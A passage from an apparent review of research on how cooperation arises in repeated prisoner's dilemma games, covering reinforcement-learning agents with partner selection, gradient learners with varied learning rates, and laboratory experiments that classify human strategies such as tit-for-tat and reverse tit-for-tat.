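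ALLC depends on the tit-for-tat agents for protection, because an exploiter can't tell the two apart when both have just cooperated. An ALLD agent that chooses a partner with a clean record earns 4 points if the partner is ALLC, but only 1 if the partner is a tit-for-tat agent, which sees the ALLD agent's last defection and defects. If ALLC agents make up a fraction a of the partners with clean records, the defector averages 1 + 3a points in the games it starts. Cooperative agents earn 3 points from each other, so the defector does worse than they do when a is below 2/3.

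A longer memory weakens this protection. When Son and colleagues let agents see the last five or ten moves, defectors could pick out ALLC agents, whose records showed almost no defections, and avoid the retaliators. Mutual cooperation still reached about the same level, but it took around 100,000 rounds instead of 50,000.

Agents keep playing tit-for-tat even though ALLC earns a higher payoff, probably in part because a Q-learning agent never compares its payoff with anyone else's. It only compares cooperating with defecting, one row of its Q-table at a time. Against a partner who has just defected, defecting usually earns more in that round, while the loss of popularity comes later and is harder to trace to the defection. An imitator would notice that its ALLC neighbour earned more. In evolutionary models, that comparison is how ALLC displaces tit-for-tat and lets defectors back in.

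Anastassacos and colleagues found that with more exploration, the population passed through the phases faster but cooperated less at the end. With too little exploration, the agents did not reach the cooperative phase even in twice as many episodes.

### Copying a move made against someone else

Tit-for-tat means something slightly different in these experiments because agents change partners. With a fixed opponent, a tit-for-tat player copies the last move that opponent made against it. Here, the partner's last move may have been made against another agent, so a tit-for-tat agent is responding to its partner's reputation and may punish a partner that has never harmed it.

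The record also omits the reason for a defection. Suppose Ann defects against Dan because Dan is a known defector. Bob then meets Ann, sees her defection and defects against her. Carol meets Bob next and defects against him. Each has followed tit-for-tat correctly, but all three now look untrustworthy because of one justified punishment.

Mistakes spread in the same way. Suppose that a program pairs agents at random in every round, that a share a of them play ALLC and the rest tit-for-tat, and that each move goes wrong with probability e. In the long run, the share of moves that are defections is

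d = e / [1 − (1 − a)(1 − 2e)].

A population of only tit-for-tat agents would defect half of the time at an error rate of 2.5%, the rate that exploration produced in the 2020 experiment. Two tit-for-tat players who keep retaliating against each other also defect half of the time, but here the retaliation spreads through the group. If 20% of the agents play ALLC, the share of defections drops to about 10%, because a chain of retaliation ends when it reaches an agent that always cooperates. Agents who choose their partners won't follow this formula exactly, but the calculation suggests that ALLC agents stop tit-for-tat agents from punishing each other indefinitely, and that tit-for-tat agents protect ALLC agents in return by making it unprofitable to exploit them.

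### Agents that can only stay or leave

In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) gave agents much less choice of partner than they would have with a public list. The 20 agents played in pairs, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before each round, either partner could end the relationship, and a program then paired the separated agents at random. Each agent still saw only its current partner's last move.

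The agent now makes two decisions, each with its own two-row table. The table for staying or leaving also produces four fixed rules: always stay, always leave, stay with cooperators and leave defectors (Out-for-Tat), or do the reverse. With the four rules for the game itself, this makes 16 combinations.

Over the first 500 episodes of 20 rounds each, the agents learned to defect. By episode 3,000 they had begun to learn Out-for-Tat, while most were still defecting in the game. Tit-for-tat and ALLC spread only afterwards, and by episode 100,000 nearly 80% of agents cooperated. In longer runs, cooperation levelled off at about 85%. Almost half of the agents eventually combined Out-for-Tat with tit-for-tat or ALLC. Most of the remaining changes of partner came from ALLD agents.

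Leung and Turrini explain the order by how easy the two rules are to learn. Staying with a cooperator is good for any agent, including one that intends to exploit it, and an agent loses nothing by leaving a defector. But an agent that cooperates with a cooperator immediately gives up 2 points, and it benefits only if the partner stays and continues to cooperate.

Once enough agents leave defectors, defectors do worse, because cooperative pairs stay together and the agents still available as partners are increasingly defectors. A defector averages 1 + 4y, where y is the share of the agents it meets that cooperate with it. If y is below one half, this is less than the 3 that a settled cooperator earns. When Leung and Turrini forced all agents to follow Out-for-Tat, cooperation rose faster and again passed 80%, which supports the idea that leaving defectors drives the rise in cooperation.

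An agent that leaves a defector can no longer retaliate against it. It responds instead to its new partner's last move against someone else, so, as Leung and Turrini note, it may take its revenge on the next partner. Within a pair that stays together, tit-for-tat works as usual.

The result may depend on the method of exploration. Leung and Turrini used the Boltzmann method, under which agents almost stop experimenting once one action's value is well above the other's. An agent that has settled on cooperating may then go a very long time without learning what defecting would earn. Leung and Turrini warn that cooperative pairs might not stay stable if agents explored at a fixed rate.

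### Cooperation by leaving alone

Retaliation isn't always necessary for cooperation if agents can drop each other quickly enough. In *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini (2024) simulated 1,000 agents on a network, each with about 30 neighbours. Each agent either cooperated with all of its neighbours or defected against all of them, so none could play tit-for-tat. Agents used Q-learning only to decide which links to keep, and they copied whether to cooperate or defect from neighbours who earned more.

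More than 90% of agents learned Out-for-Tat in the first fifth of the run. The whole population then cooperated, even with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, if agents could change their links often enough relative to how often they copied each other. If they copied too often, defection spread before cooperators could separate themselves from defectors.

Where defection won, some agents went back to always staying with their partner, which was reasonable because an agent that left one defector would probably get another. Out-for-Tat is therefore partly a consequence of cooperation as well as a cause of it. In the stag hunt, the agents learned Out-for-Tat and cooperated fully, but in the most extreme snowdrift games cooperation reached only about 80%, because a cooperator there loses little or nothing by staying with a defector.

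### Partners with hidden pasts

In the experiments where agents learned both how to play and whom to play with, they could look up a stranger's last move. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) removed this information. It kept the 20 agents, the payoffs and the option to leave, but an agent knew nothing about a new partner until they had played once. Each agent had one policy for the first round with a new partner and another for all later rounds.

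When an agent's past is hidden from new partners, it can easily defect against one partner, leave and move on to another. In the early episodes, some agents learned to do this by leaving partners who had just cooperated. Nearly all agents learned to defect in the first round of every partnership.

Agents still learned to stay with a new partner after the opening defection and to cooperate from the second round, when they played tit-for-tat or ALLC. When choosing whether to keep a partner, they mostly followed Out-for-Tat or always stayed. Mutual cooperation reached about 75% after 5 million episodes. It could hardly have gone much higher, because about a quarter of the agents still changed partners each round and new pairs almost always began by defecting.

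Russell and colleagues call the opening defection a "hazing period". It lowers an agent's score each time the agent changes partners. An agent that cheats an established partner gets 5, loses the partner and gets 1 in the first round with the next one. The total of 6 points over two rounds is the same as it would have got by cooperating. If every new partner cooperated from the second round, one round of hazing would therefore only just remove the profit from cheating. Changing partners is less attractive than this because some of the available partners are persistent defectors.

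The agents also learn differently, by adding up all the rewards they receive until the end of the episode instead of estimating future rewards from the next row. A move can therefore get credit for what a partner does several rounds later, which the one-step rule can't provide when two agents play only each other.

Russell and colleagues then added a third policy stage, so agents had separate policies for the first round, the second round and all later rounds. The agents mostly defected in the first two rounds and cooperated afterwards, and mutual cooperation was only about 60% after 10 million episodes. Two initial rounds of defection deter cheating better than one, because a cheater gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points over three rounds, compared with 9 for cooperating. But every new partnership then wastes two rounds instead of one. Russell and colleagues attribute the decline to the greater variety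 of strategies and frequent switching, which make it harder for agents to learn which behaviour earns the most points in the long run.

### How much agents need to see

Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, tested how far the 2020 result depends on public records. Agents could again choose anyone as a partner, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, but each remembered only the last move each other agent had made against it. In the main experiments with 30 agents, the chosen agent, as well as the one choosing, learned from the game whom to choose in future. In a further version, one randomly selected agent watched each game and remembered both moves.

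| What agents know about each other | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| Their own games only | Below 20% |
| Their own games, with both partners learning whom to choose | Just above 40% |
| The same, plus one random observer per game | Above 90% |

With personal memories, cooperation collapsed and most agents ended up always defecting (ALLD), even though retaliation was always direct, since an agent copied only what its partner had last done to it. Each agent had 29 others to keep track of and met few of them, so most of its memories were missing or out of date. The agents responded by returning to familiar partners, choosing only about 1.5 different ones per episode on average, compared with 4.3 when there were observers.

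One observer per game gives each agent about two extra memories per round, which was enough for cooperation. Agents didn't need full access to public records either, since cooperation reached about 85% when they had access only 30% of the time. With 50 agents and one observer, cooperation was also about 85%, and a second observer brought it back above 90%.

Reverse tit-for-tat lasted longer in this experiment than in the one from 2020. All four types were about equally common for the first 1,000 episodes, and their shares changed only slightly until about episode 12,500. During that time, ALLD and reverse tit-for-tat agents sought out ALLC agents and exploited them. Tit-for-tat then spread, and by episode 17,000 it was the most common strategy, followed by ALLC.

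More information can also reduce cooperation. Son and colleagues repeated the partner-selection experiment with 32 agents and showed each one its partner's identity and last move. Mutual cooperation fell below 30%. Each agent faced 62 situations instead of two (31 possible partners with two last moves each) and could learn a separate response to each. Son and colleagues argue that this favours defectors, because a defector needs to learn only how to treat its chosen victim, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against every exploiter separately. When agents also saw the last five or ten moves, they relied less on identity, and cooperation rose above 50%.

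### What chosen parameters can establish

These simulations show that selfish agents with a one-move memory can learn to cooperate without a built-in preference for it. They also give good evidence that partner selection matters, because the comparison with random pairing changes only how agents meet, not the learning rule or payoffs.

These results are much weaker evidence of how often cooperation would emerge under other settings. Leung and Turrini searched for a good learning rate between 0.01 and 0.1. For the observer experiment, Leung, Turrini and colleagues searched over both learning and exploration rates, and when they raised the exploration rate from 1% to 5%, cooperation stayed below 80%. Averaging over 14 or 20 runs helps show how much chance affects the results at the chosen settings, but not how rare those settings are.

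*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) maps how two Q-learning agents behave across many learning rates and discount factors. Depending on these settings, the agents reach high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection. Such a map is more informative than the result from a single well-chosen setting. The partner-selection experiments have no such map, so their episode counts are best read as showing the order of events. Cooperation took about 15,000 episodes in one design and millions in another.

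The order of events is also limited evidence of what causes cooperation. Tit-for-tat spread just before cooperation in the 2020 experiment, and Anastassacos and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires it. A direct test would be to prevent agents from learning tit-for-tat and see whether they still cooperate. The network simulation without tit-for-tat suggests that they sometimes would, if they could leave defectors quickly. Blocking reverse tit-for-tat would show whether its early presence affects the outcome, but none of these experiments included that test.

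Proofs can cover a range of settings, though usually for simpler agents. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) note in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* that the evidence for partner selection comes largely from simulations. They derive conditions for cooperation among agents that follow the payoff gradient instead of keeping a table of Q-values.

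## Agents that learn by following the payoff gradient

Unlike Q-learning agents, agents that follow the payoff gradient adjust p and q directly, so they can stop anywhere on the square, not only at its corners.

### Which way the two probabilities move

Suppose that player 1 meets player 2 in the donation game, and that player 2 cooperates in a share x₂ of rounds. The gradient that Wolfe and Plotkin use can be written quite compactly. Player 1's payoff changes with p₁ and q₁ at the rates

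(br₂ − c)x₂/(1 − r₁r₂) and (br₂ − c)(1 − x₂)/(1 − r₁r₂).

Here br₂ − c is the net gain from one more unit of cooperation, and player 1 uses p₁ with frequency x₂ and q₁ with frequency 1 − x₂.

For example, take b = 1 and c = 1/2, with player 1 at (0.6, 0.3) and player 2 at (0.9, 0.2). The two rates are 0.13 and 0.12. Player 1 multiplies them by its learning rate, say 0.2, and moves to about (0.63, 0.32). If a step would take an agent out of the square, the agent stops at the edge.

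Against a single opponent, p and q always move in the same direction, but in a mixed population they can move in opposite directions, because opponents who cooperate a lot mostly affect p and those who rarely cooperate mostly affect q.

### Two learners usually end up defecting

When c is half of b, only one eighth of the strategies in the square reciprocate enough that cooperating with them raises an agent's payoff. An agent facing a randomly drawn opponent therefore has a seven in eight chance of learning to cooperate less, and both players start in the cooperative region in only one pair in 64.

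In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), mutual cooperation scored −1 a round and mutual defection −2. Pairs of ordinary gradient learners that remembered both sides' last moves averaged −1.98 over 50 runs, which means they almost always defected. When each agent instead predicted its opponent's next update and allowed for its own influence on that update, pairs averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. But this method looks only one step ahead, and *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) showed that an opponent that optimises for longer can exploit agents trained with a later version of it.

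Players also learn to defect without exact gradients. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021), each player tried small random changes to its strategy and kept those that raised its payoff. With b = 2 and c = 1, only about 6% of 100,000 random starts ended in mutual cooperation.

When players see only the opponent's last move, the outcome depends on their starting strategies. Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019), in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied learners on the reactive square whose probabilities change more slowly near 0 and 1. If T + S is no larger than R + P, as in the donation game, these pairs end in either full cooperation or full defection. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, one player can also keep exploiting the other indefinitely. The exploited player cooperates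 more and earns less, but cannot raise its payoff by changing its strategy slightly.

### A population with different learning rates

Wolfe and Plotkin put 2,500 agents on the square, drawing p and q uniformly between 0.001 and 0.999. The benefit b is 1 and the cost c is 1/2. At each step, every agent plays all the others and itself and computes the gradient of its average payoff. Then all the agents move along their gradients at once. In one version they share a learning rate of 0.2, and in the other each has its own fixed rate, drawn uniformly between 0.01 and 0.39.

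The population with a common rate ends at always-defect, while the one with varied rates approaches generous tit-for-tat, where payoffs are close to those of full cooperation. The two versions are otherwise identical, and agents never copy each other.

Both populations become less forgiving at first, because against the initial mix every agent on the square, even one at tit-for-tat, gains by lowering both p and q. As the faster learners gather near ALLD, the others change direction. An agent rarely uses p against an opponent who almost never cooperates, so against a population of ALLD players q falls 999 times as fast as p. If an agent still has a high p at this point, its q can fall to 0 while its p drops by only about 0.001.

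Slow learners benefit from this timing. At the tit-for-tat corner, the first gradient step lowers p by 0.06 for the fastest learner and by less than 0.002 for the slowest. By the time the slow learners have moved far, most of the population defects and the slow learners' p is no longer falling much. When all agents share a learning rate of 0.2, none learns slowly enough to benefit in this way.

Eventually every agent has q at its minimum, and they differ only in p. The population with varied rates now has more agents at ALLD than the other one and a lower average p, but its highest values of p are higher. These matter more than the average, because highly reciprocal agents have a strong effect on each other. The table gives the pull of a single opponent on an agent's p, in thousandths per step at a learning rate of 1, calculated from Wolfe and Plotkin's formula:

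| Agent's own p | Opponent with p near 0 | Opponent with p = 0.6 | Opponent with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Near 0** | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **0.6** | −0.5 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| **0.9** | −0.5 | 0.8 | 21 |

For an agent with p = 0.9, one opponent like itself outweighs about 42 defectors. Two agents with p = 0.6 cannot offset even one defector each. A small group near tit-for-tat can therefore keep raising p in a population that mostly defects, while a larger group of agents with moderate p drifts down to ALLD.

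Wolfe and Plotkin tested this by exchanging the learning rates once q had collapsed. The population that began with varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after they gave all its agents the same, sufficiently low rate. The population that began with a common rate still reached ALLD after they gave its agents varied rates. So varied rates help early on by preserving high values of p, but the later recovery doesn't need them.

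The recovery begins at the tit-for-tat corner, where agents become more forgiving before any defector has left ALLD. The defectors then leave too, starting with the fast learners. By step 5,800 every agent has p at its maximum, and q averages 0.41. As the average approaches 1/2, a few very forgiving agents start to gain by lowering p, and most of the others then become less forgiving. One of the agents that lowered p is still at about (0.68, 0.999) when the run ends at step 25,000. In a much longer simulation with a weighted sample of 125 agents, it too comes back, and the whole sample moves very close to generous tit-for-tat.

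### What the two theorems cover

The first theorem applies once every agent has q at its minimum, and it gives a sufficient condition for each outcome. The whole population reaches ALLD in a finite number of steps if the average of the opponents' contributions to the payoff gradient in p is negative even when each contribution is set at the value most favourable to cooperation. All the agents reach tit-for-tat if the gradient in p is positive for an agent at ALLD, because it is then positive for every other agent too. In a population divided between the two strategies, with c half of b and errors very rare, this second condition holds only if more than a third of the agents play tit-for-tat.

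Both halves of the result hold for any mix of learning rates, but the tit-for-tat half also assumes that q stays at its minimum. In the full model, q rises once every agent's degree of reciprocity exceeds c/b, because they all then gain by forgiving more, and the population leaves the edge before reaching tit-for-tat. The ALLD half doesn't need this assumption, because an agent whose p is falling also gains by lowering q.

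Neither simulated population meets either condition when q first collapses. The population with a common rate meets the ALLD condition by step 1,900, so its outcome is proved from then on. The population with varied rates leaves the edge before it meets the tit-for-tat condition, so the only evidence for its recovery is the simulation.

The second theorem covers the opposite stage, when every agent has p at its maximum. The agents' gradients in q can then all be zero only if every agent is at generous tit-for-tat, which here is (0.999, 0.499). This rules out a stable mixture of stricter and more forgiving agents along that edge. The theorem does not show that a population will reach generous tit-for-tat or return to it after a disturbance.

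### Disturbances, population size and noise

Generous tit-for-tat is unstable to small disturbances, because cooperating no longer gives the higher payoff once everyone becomes slightly more forgiving. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that identical agents with a common learning rate never return to it after such a shift if the rate is low enough (at most 0.25 in this game). If the rates vary, the agents' strategies diverge at the first step. For many agents p falls for a while, but the slow learners again keep theirs high enough to bring the others back.

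They also ran 500 simulations of 250 agents under each regime, moving a random share of the agents by up to 0.01 in random directions. Every agent in every run returned to the maximum p when rates varied, but none did when the rate was common. The disturbances were small, however, and all the runs used the same payoffs.

In populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with 25 runs at each setting, cooperation became more common as b/c rose. More variation in learning rates lowered the b/c needed for cooperation, but at the lowest ratios no amount of variation was enough. With 10 agents, the outcome often depended on which strategies they happened to start with, while with 1,000 it was almost always the same for a given b/c and amount of variation.

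A common learning rate can also lead to cooperation if learning is slightly noisy. When Wolfe and Plotkin added random shifts with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.05 to each update, p rose to near 1 and q settled around the value for generous tit-for-tat. Noise did not help isolated pairs. In their simulation of 1,000 pairs with shifts of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.02, 98.9% had fallen below 5% cooperation by step 1,240. A population has enough agents that some are likely to keep a high p while the rest defect, but a pair does not.

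Real learners rarely have identical learning rates or exact gradients, so the collapse to ALLD seems the more fragile of the two results, at least for large populations with a b/c of 2 or more.

### Cooperation with a common learning rate

An earlier paper, *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021), supports the same conclusion. It simulated 1,000 gradient learners who remembered both players' last moves and all had the same learning rate. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. When the agents kept the same partner, their average payoff ended close to 1. When they were paired at random before every step, their average payoff fell at first and then rose to 3.

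The same thing happened when agents could use only reactive strategies. By step 400 most were close to ALLD, but some remained near tit-for-tat, and the others gained by cooperating with them. By step 10,000 the population reciprocated cooperation and forgave some defections.

Wolfe and Plotkin attribute this success to the brief encounters between changing partners. Random encounters make each agent's updates noisy, but that noise can't fully explain the success. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin solved an equation for an infinite population of reactive strategies in which every strategy follows its average gradient, and payoffs still recovered.

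The two models also start differently. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin drew initial probabilities from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, which puts about four times as many reactive agents close to tit-for-tat (p above 0.9 and q below 0.1) as a uniform draw does. With their payoffs, cooperating in a population that mostly defects increases an agent's payoff once opponents' degree of reciprocity passes 1/4, compared with 1/2 in the other model. Either difference could help reciprocators survive the early collapse. In the simulations with longer memory, a uniform draw still led to high payoffs, but after about a million steps instead of 100,000.

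### Agents that start near reverse tit-for-tat

Wolfe and Plotkin do not mention reverse tit-for-tat or follow the agents that start near it, but their gradient determines where those agents go. Against the initial population, an agent at that corner gains about 0.5 in payoff per unit decrease in q, more than three times the rate at the tit-for-tat corner. With a learning rate of 0.2, its q drops by about 0.1 in the first step. Its p is already at the minimum, so the agent moves down the edge of the square to ALLD, as in adaptive dynamics.

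Slow learners change in the same way but take longer. A low learning rate doesn't help here, because these agents have no high p to preserve. Once every q is at its minimum, no agent can have a negative degree of reciprocity. Agents that began near reverse tit-for-tat are ordinary defectors by then, and if the population recovers, they recover with it.

They may still affect the outcome before they disappear. Half of the starting population has a negative degree of reciprocity, and these agents account for almost all of the initial pull away from tit-for-tat. In the other half, agents above 1/2 pull a tit-for-tat agent towards cooperation, which roughly cancels the pull towards defection from those below 1/2. Without the negative half, agents at tit-for-tat would hardly move at first, and those at ALLC would still become less cooperative, but more slowly, so high values of p should survive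 more easily. Wolfe and Plotkin report no simulation with that half removed, so it remains open whether a common learning rate would then be enough for cooperation at these payoffs.

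## Experiments with people and language models

Unlike simulated agents, which can use only the rules their designers allow, people bring their own rules to a game, and an experimenter normally sees only their moves. In one simple game, though, people can state their complete rule by saying whether they would cooperate if the other player cooperated and whether they would if the other player defected. The four possible pairs of answers match the four types.

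### The four types in a one-shot game

In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. An experimenter can ask people in advance how they would respond, as second mover, to cooperation and to defection. Those two questions and a third about their own first move are enough to classify someone. The usual alternative, a game about contributions to a common pool, takes about 22 questions, according to *Conditional cooperation* (2023).

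*Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020) reports the answers of 96 students in Zurich, who played the game once for money. The students also estimated how often other second movers would cooperate, and earned more if their estimates were accurate.

| Type | Corresponding rule | Share | Cooperated as first mover | Expected cooperation after cooperating | Expected cooperation after defecting |
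|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional defector** | ALLD | 47% | 29% | 35% | 21% |
| **Conditional cooperator** | Tit-for-tat | 38% | 92% | 67% | 12% |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | ALLC | 9% | 78% | 61% | 19% |
| **Mismatcher** | Reverse tit-for-tat | 6% | 17% | 27% | 39% |

Only six people were mismatchers, and some of them may have made a mistake. A defector who answers only the question about defection wrongly looks like a mismatcher, and errors in about one answer in ten would be enough to produce all six. But their answers were consistent with each other. On average they expected others to cooperate more after a defection, and five of the six defected as first movers.

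The six mismatchers also lower the group's degree of reciprocity. Second movers cooperated 47% of the time after cooperation and 16% of the time after defection, so the degree of reciprocity was 0.31. Without the mismatchers it would have been 0.40. In a donation game, a first mover gains by cooperating if c/b is below the degree of reciprocity. If the cost were 35% of the benefit, leaving out the mismatchers would therefore change the best first move from defection to cooperation.

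A person's type isn't fixed, since most people change their answers when the payoffs vary. Second movers are less likely to return cooperation when they would gain more by exploiting it, or when exploiting it would hurt the first mover less.

The shares also may not carry over to repeated games. A second mover in a one-shot game gains nothing by cooperating, so the conditional cooperators gave up money to return a favour. In a repeated game, a purely selfish player might copy the opponent's moves to keep a profitable relationship going. Reuben and Suetens, in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, propose separating the two motives by observing how the same person behaves with and without future rounds to consider.

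The timing also differs, because a second mover knows what the first mover has just done, whereas a tit-for-tat player in the usual repeated game chooses without knowing what the opponent will do in that round. This uncertainty can affect cooperation. In *Empirical evidence on repeated sequential games*, letting players move in turn raised cooperation by around 40 percentage points when the incentives to cooperate were moderate, but made little difference when they were very weak or very strong.

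### Asking people for a complete plan

The same idea works in a repeated game if people answer a few more questions. In *Strategy Choice in The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2019), 246 people first played repeated games by hand. They then wrote a plan, choosing an opening move and a reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They continued to play by hand for 20 minutes, during which they could compare their moves with the plan and revise it. In the final stage, the plan determined every move.

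The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R either 32 or 48. The table gives the percentage of people who ended up with each plan:

| Continuation probability | R | ALLD | Tit-for-tat | ALLC | Suspicious tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Reverse tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 32 | 58 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| **0.75** | 32 | 41 | 11 | 2 | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| **0.9** | 32 | 14 | 42 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
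| **0.5** | 48 | 32 | 13 | 4 | 5 | 36 | 0 |
| **0.75** | 48 | 9 | 33 | 9 | 0 | 39 | 0 |

About two thirds of the 246 participants chose a plan that ignores their own last move, and most of the rest chose grim trigger. With the lower reward, tit-for-tat became much more popular as games got longer. Its share jumped to 42% at δ = 0.9, where it first becomes a Nash equilibrium at those payoffs. With the higher reward, it is an equilibrium from δ = 0.08, but almost a third of people still chose ALLD at δ = 0.5. A cooperative equilibrium therefore helps, but it doesn't ensure that people will cooperate.

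Nobody chose reverse tit-for-tat with either opening, though anyone could have built it by answering the five questions. Random answers would have produced about fifteen such plans. In further sessions, another 162 people could pick a strategy from a menu or build their own. Reverse tit-for-tat wasn't on the menu, and nobody built it. Nobody ended up with ALLC either, although the menu included it.

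Writing a plan might change how people behave. For the four treatments with δ of 0.5 or 0.75, Dal Bó and Fréchette compared cooperation with and without the request for a plan, including data from an earlier experiment. The estimated differences were about four percentage points or less. This suggests that the request had little effect on how much people cooperated, but it can't show that they would have followed the same rules without it.

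### Estimating strategies from moves

In most experiments, people's moves are the only evidence of their strategies. Researchers usually start with a list of candidate strategies and assume that each person follows one of them, with occasional lapses. Suppose that people make the move their strategy prescribes 90% of the time. If nine of somebody's ten moves agree with tit-for-tat and six agree with ALLD, the moves are 729 times as probable under tit-for-tat (0.9⁹ × 0.1 against 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴). A computer calculates these probabilities for every person and every candidate, then looks for the lapse rate and the share of people using each strategy that make all the moves most probable.

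A strategy that isn't on the list gets no share, however many people use it, and its users count towards whichever candidates resemble it most. Candidates that produce the same moves are also hard to tell apart. If two people cooperate throughout, each could be using tit-for-tat, grim trigger or ALLC.

Dal Bó and Fréchette could check the method because their participants had a written plan while they played by hand. Among people with one of five common plans at δ = 0.75 and R = 48, 36% had written tit-for-tat, but the estimate from their moves was 13%. The estimates were too high for grim trigger (56% instead of 41%) and ALLC (17% instead of 9%), and nearly right for ALLD (15% instead of 14%). At δ = 0.9 and R = 32, the estimate for tit-for-tat was exactly right. Estimates of how many people always defect therefore seem more reliable than estimates of which cooperative strategy the others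 use.

Errors make the cooperative strategies easier to distinguish, because players then have defections to respond to. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play donation games with a continuation probability of 7/8. In most treatments, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players knew the error rate and learned when it had changed their own move, but they couldn't tell whether an opponent's defection was deliberate. These are the estimated shares in the last four games of each session, in per cent:

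| Error rate | b/c | ALLD | Tit-for-tat | ALLC | Suspicious tit-for-tat | Other strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 4 | 7 | 14 | 24 | 9 | 46 |
| **1/16** | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 86 |
| **1/8** | 4 | 23 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 64 |
| **1/8** | 2.5 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 72 |
| **1/8** | 2 | 17 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 74 |
| **1/8** | 1.5 | 29 | 19 | 0 | 14 | 38 |

Reverse tit-for-tat was not among the 20 candidate strategies, so its absence from these results is not evidence that people didn't use it. The method might have missed it even if it had been included. In tests on simulated data, the method could miss strategies used by fewer than 5% of players, and the Zurich experiment suggests that about 5% use reverse tit-for-tat.

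Adding errors cut the share of people playing tit-for-tat by more than half wherever cooperation was an equilibrium. Many people instead waited for two or three defections before retaliating. When b/c was at least 2, they cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Several said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident.

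In evolutionary models, generous tit-for-tat avoids endless retaliation by forgiving some defections at random. People do much the same, except that they seem to count defections instead of forgiving at random. When Fudenberg and colleagues added random forgiveness to the candidate strategies, most of the leniency still came from strategies with longer memories. Strategies that use at most the opponent's last move accounted for 33% of players in the games with errors and 76% in those without.

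Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an online record of replications. But people in a laboratory have little else to think about. Baek and colleagues cite experiments by Wedekind and Milinski that suggest a trade-off between playing a sophisticated strategy and doing well at a second task, so people with other things on their minds may rely on shorter memories.

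### Whether a player's own last move matters

Breitmoser (2015), in *Cooperation, but No Reciprocity*, argues that people in these experiments use "semi-grim" strategies rather than tit-for-tat. These strategies mostly cooperate after mutual cooperation, mostly defect after mutual defection, and randomise if only one player cooperated, whichever player that was.

*Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, a working paper by Breitmoser (2013), analyses about 37,000 decisions by 748 people in four experiments. People cooperated about 90% of the time after mutual cooperation, 30% when only one player had cooperated, whether it was them or their partner, and 10% after mutual defection. A tit-for-tat player would cooperate far more often after exploiting a cooperator than after being exploited, but people's cooperation rates after these two outcomes differed significantly in only one of 18 treatments.

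This pattern depends on the player's own last move as well as the opponent's, so no reactive strategy can produce it. A researcher who recorded only the opponent's last move could easily mistake it for tit-for-tat with many errors, because the player still cooperates more often after the opponent cooperates than after the opponent defects.

Semi-grim play also gives a possible reason for when cooperation begins. Breitmoser shows that a robust equilibrium of this kind exists only if

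δ ≥ (T + P − S − R)/(T − S).

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo had already found that this threshold predicts cooperation well. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is 0.6, compared with 2/3 for tit-for-tat and 1/2 for grim trigger. It also fits Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, where it is 0.82 with the lower reward and 0.39 with the higher one. In the stage when people had plans but still played by hand, they cooperated in the first round 9% and 28% of the time in the two treatments below the threshold, and between 62% and 83% of the time in the three above it.

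The average rates are weaker evidence about individuals because different people contribute to each rate. The rate after exploiting a cooperator comes mostly from people who often defect, while the rate after being exploited by a defector comes mostly from people who often cooperate. A mixture of people with fixed strategies can therefore look like a population of semi-grim players. Breitmoser addresses this by also estimating individual strategies, and finds that semi-grim play becomes more common as δ rises.

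Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this directly by letting people build strategies that randomise. Their 124 participants chose the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four outcomes, to the nearest percentage point, which allowed about ten billion strategies. The continuation probability was 0.95. Participants played ten games by hand and ten to try out their strategies. They then committed to a strategy for 20 games, revised it, and committed again for another 20.

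Two thirds of the final strategies involved some randomness, but nobody built a semi-grim strategy. Even when Romero and Rosokha allowed deviations of up to 25 percentage points, only ten people's strategies counted as semi-grim. Of the 39 people whose strategies had no randomness, 37 chose tit-for-tat, grim trigger or ALLD. Grouping similar strategies put 27 people near tit-for-tat, 24 near grim trigger and 15 near ALLD. Another 21 used a looser version of tit-for-tat, typically cooperating about 60% of the time after defecting against a cooperator and 25% of the time after cooperating with a defector. No group resembled ALLC or reverse tit-for-tat, although participants could have built either. Strategies became less random from the first commitment to the second.

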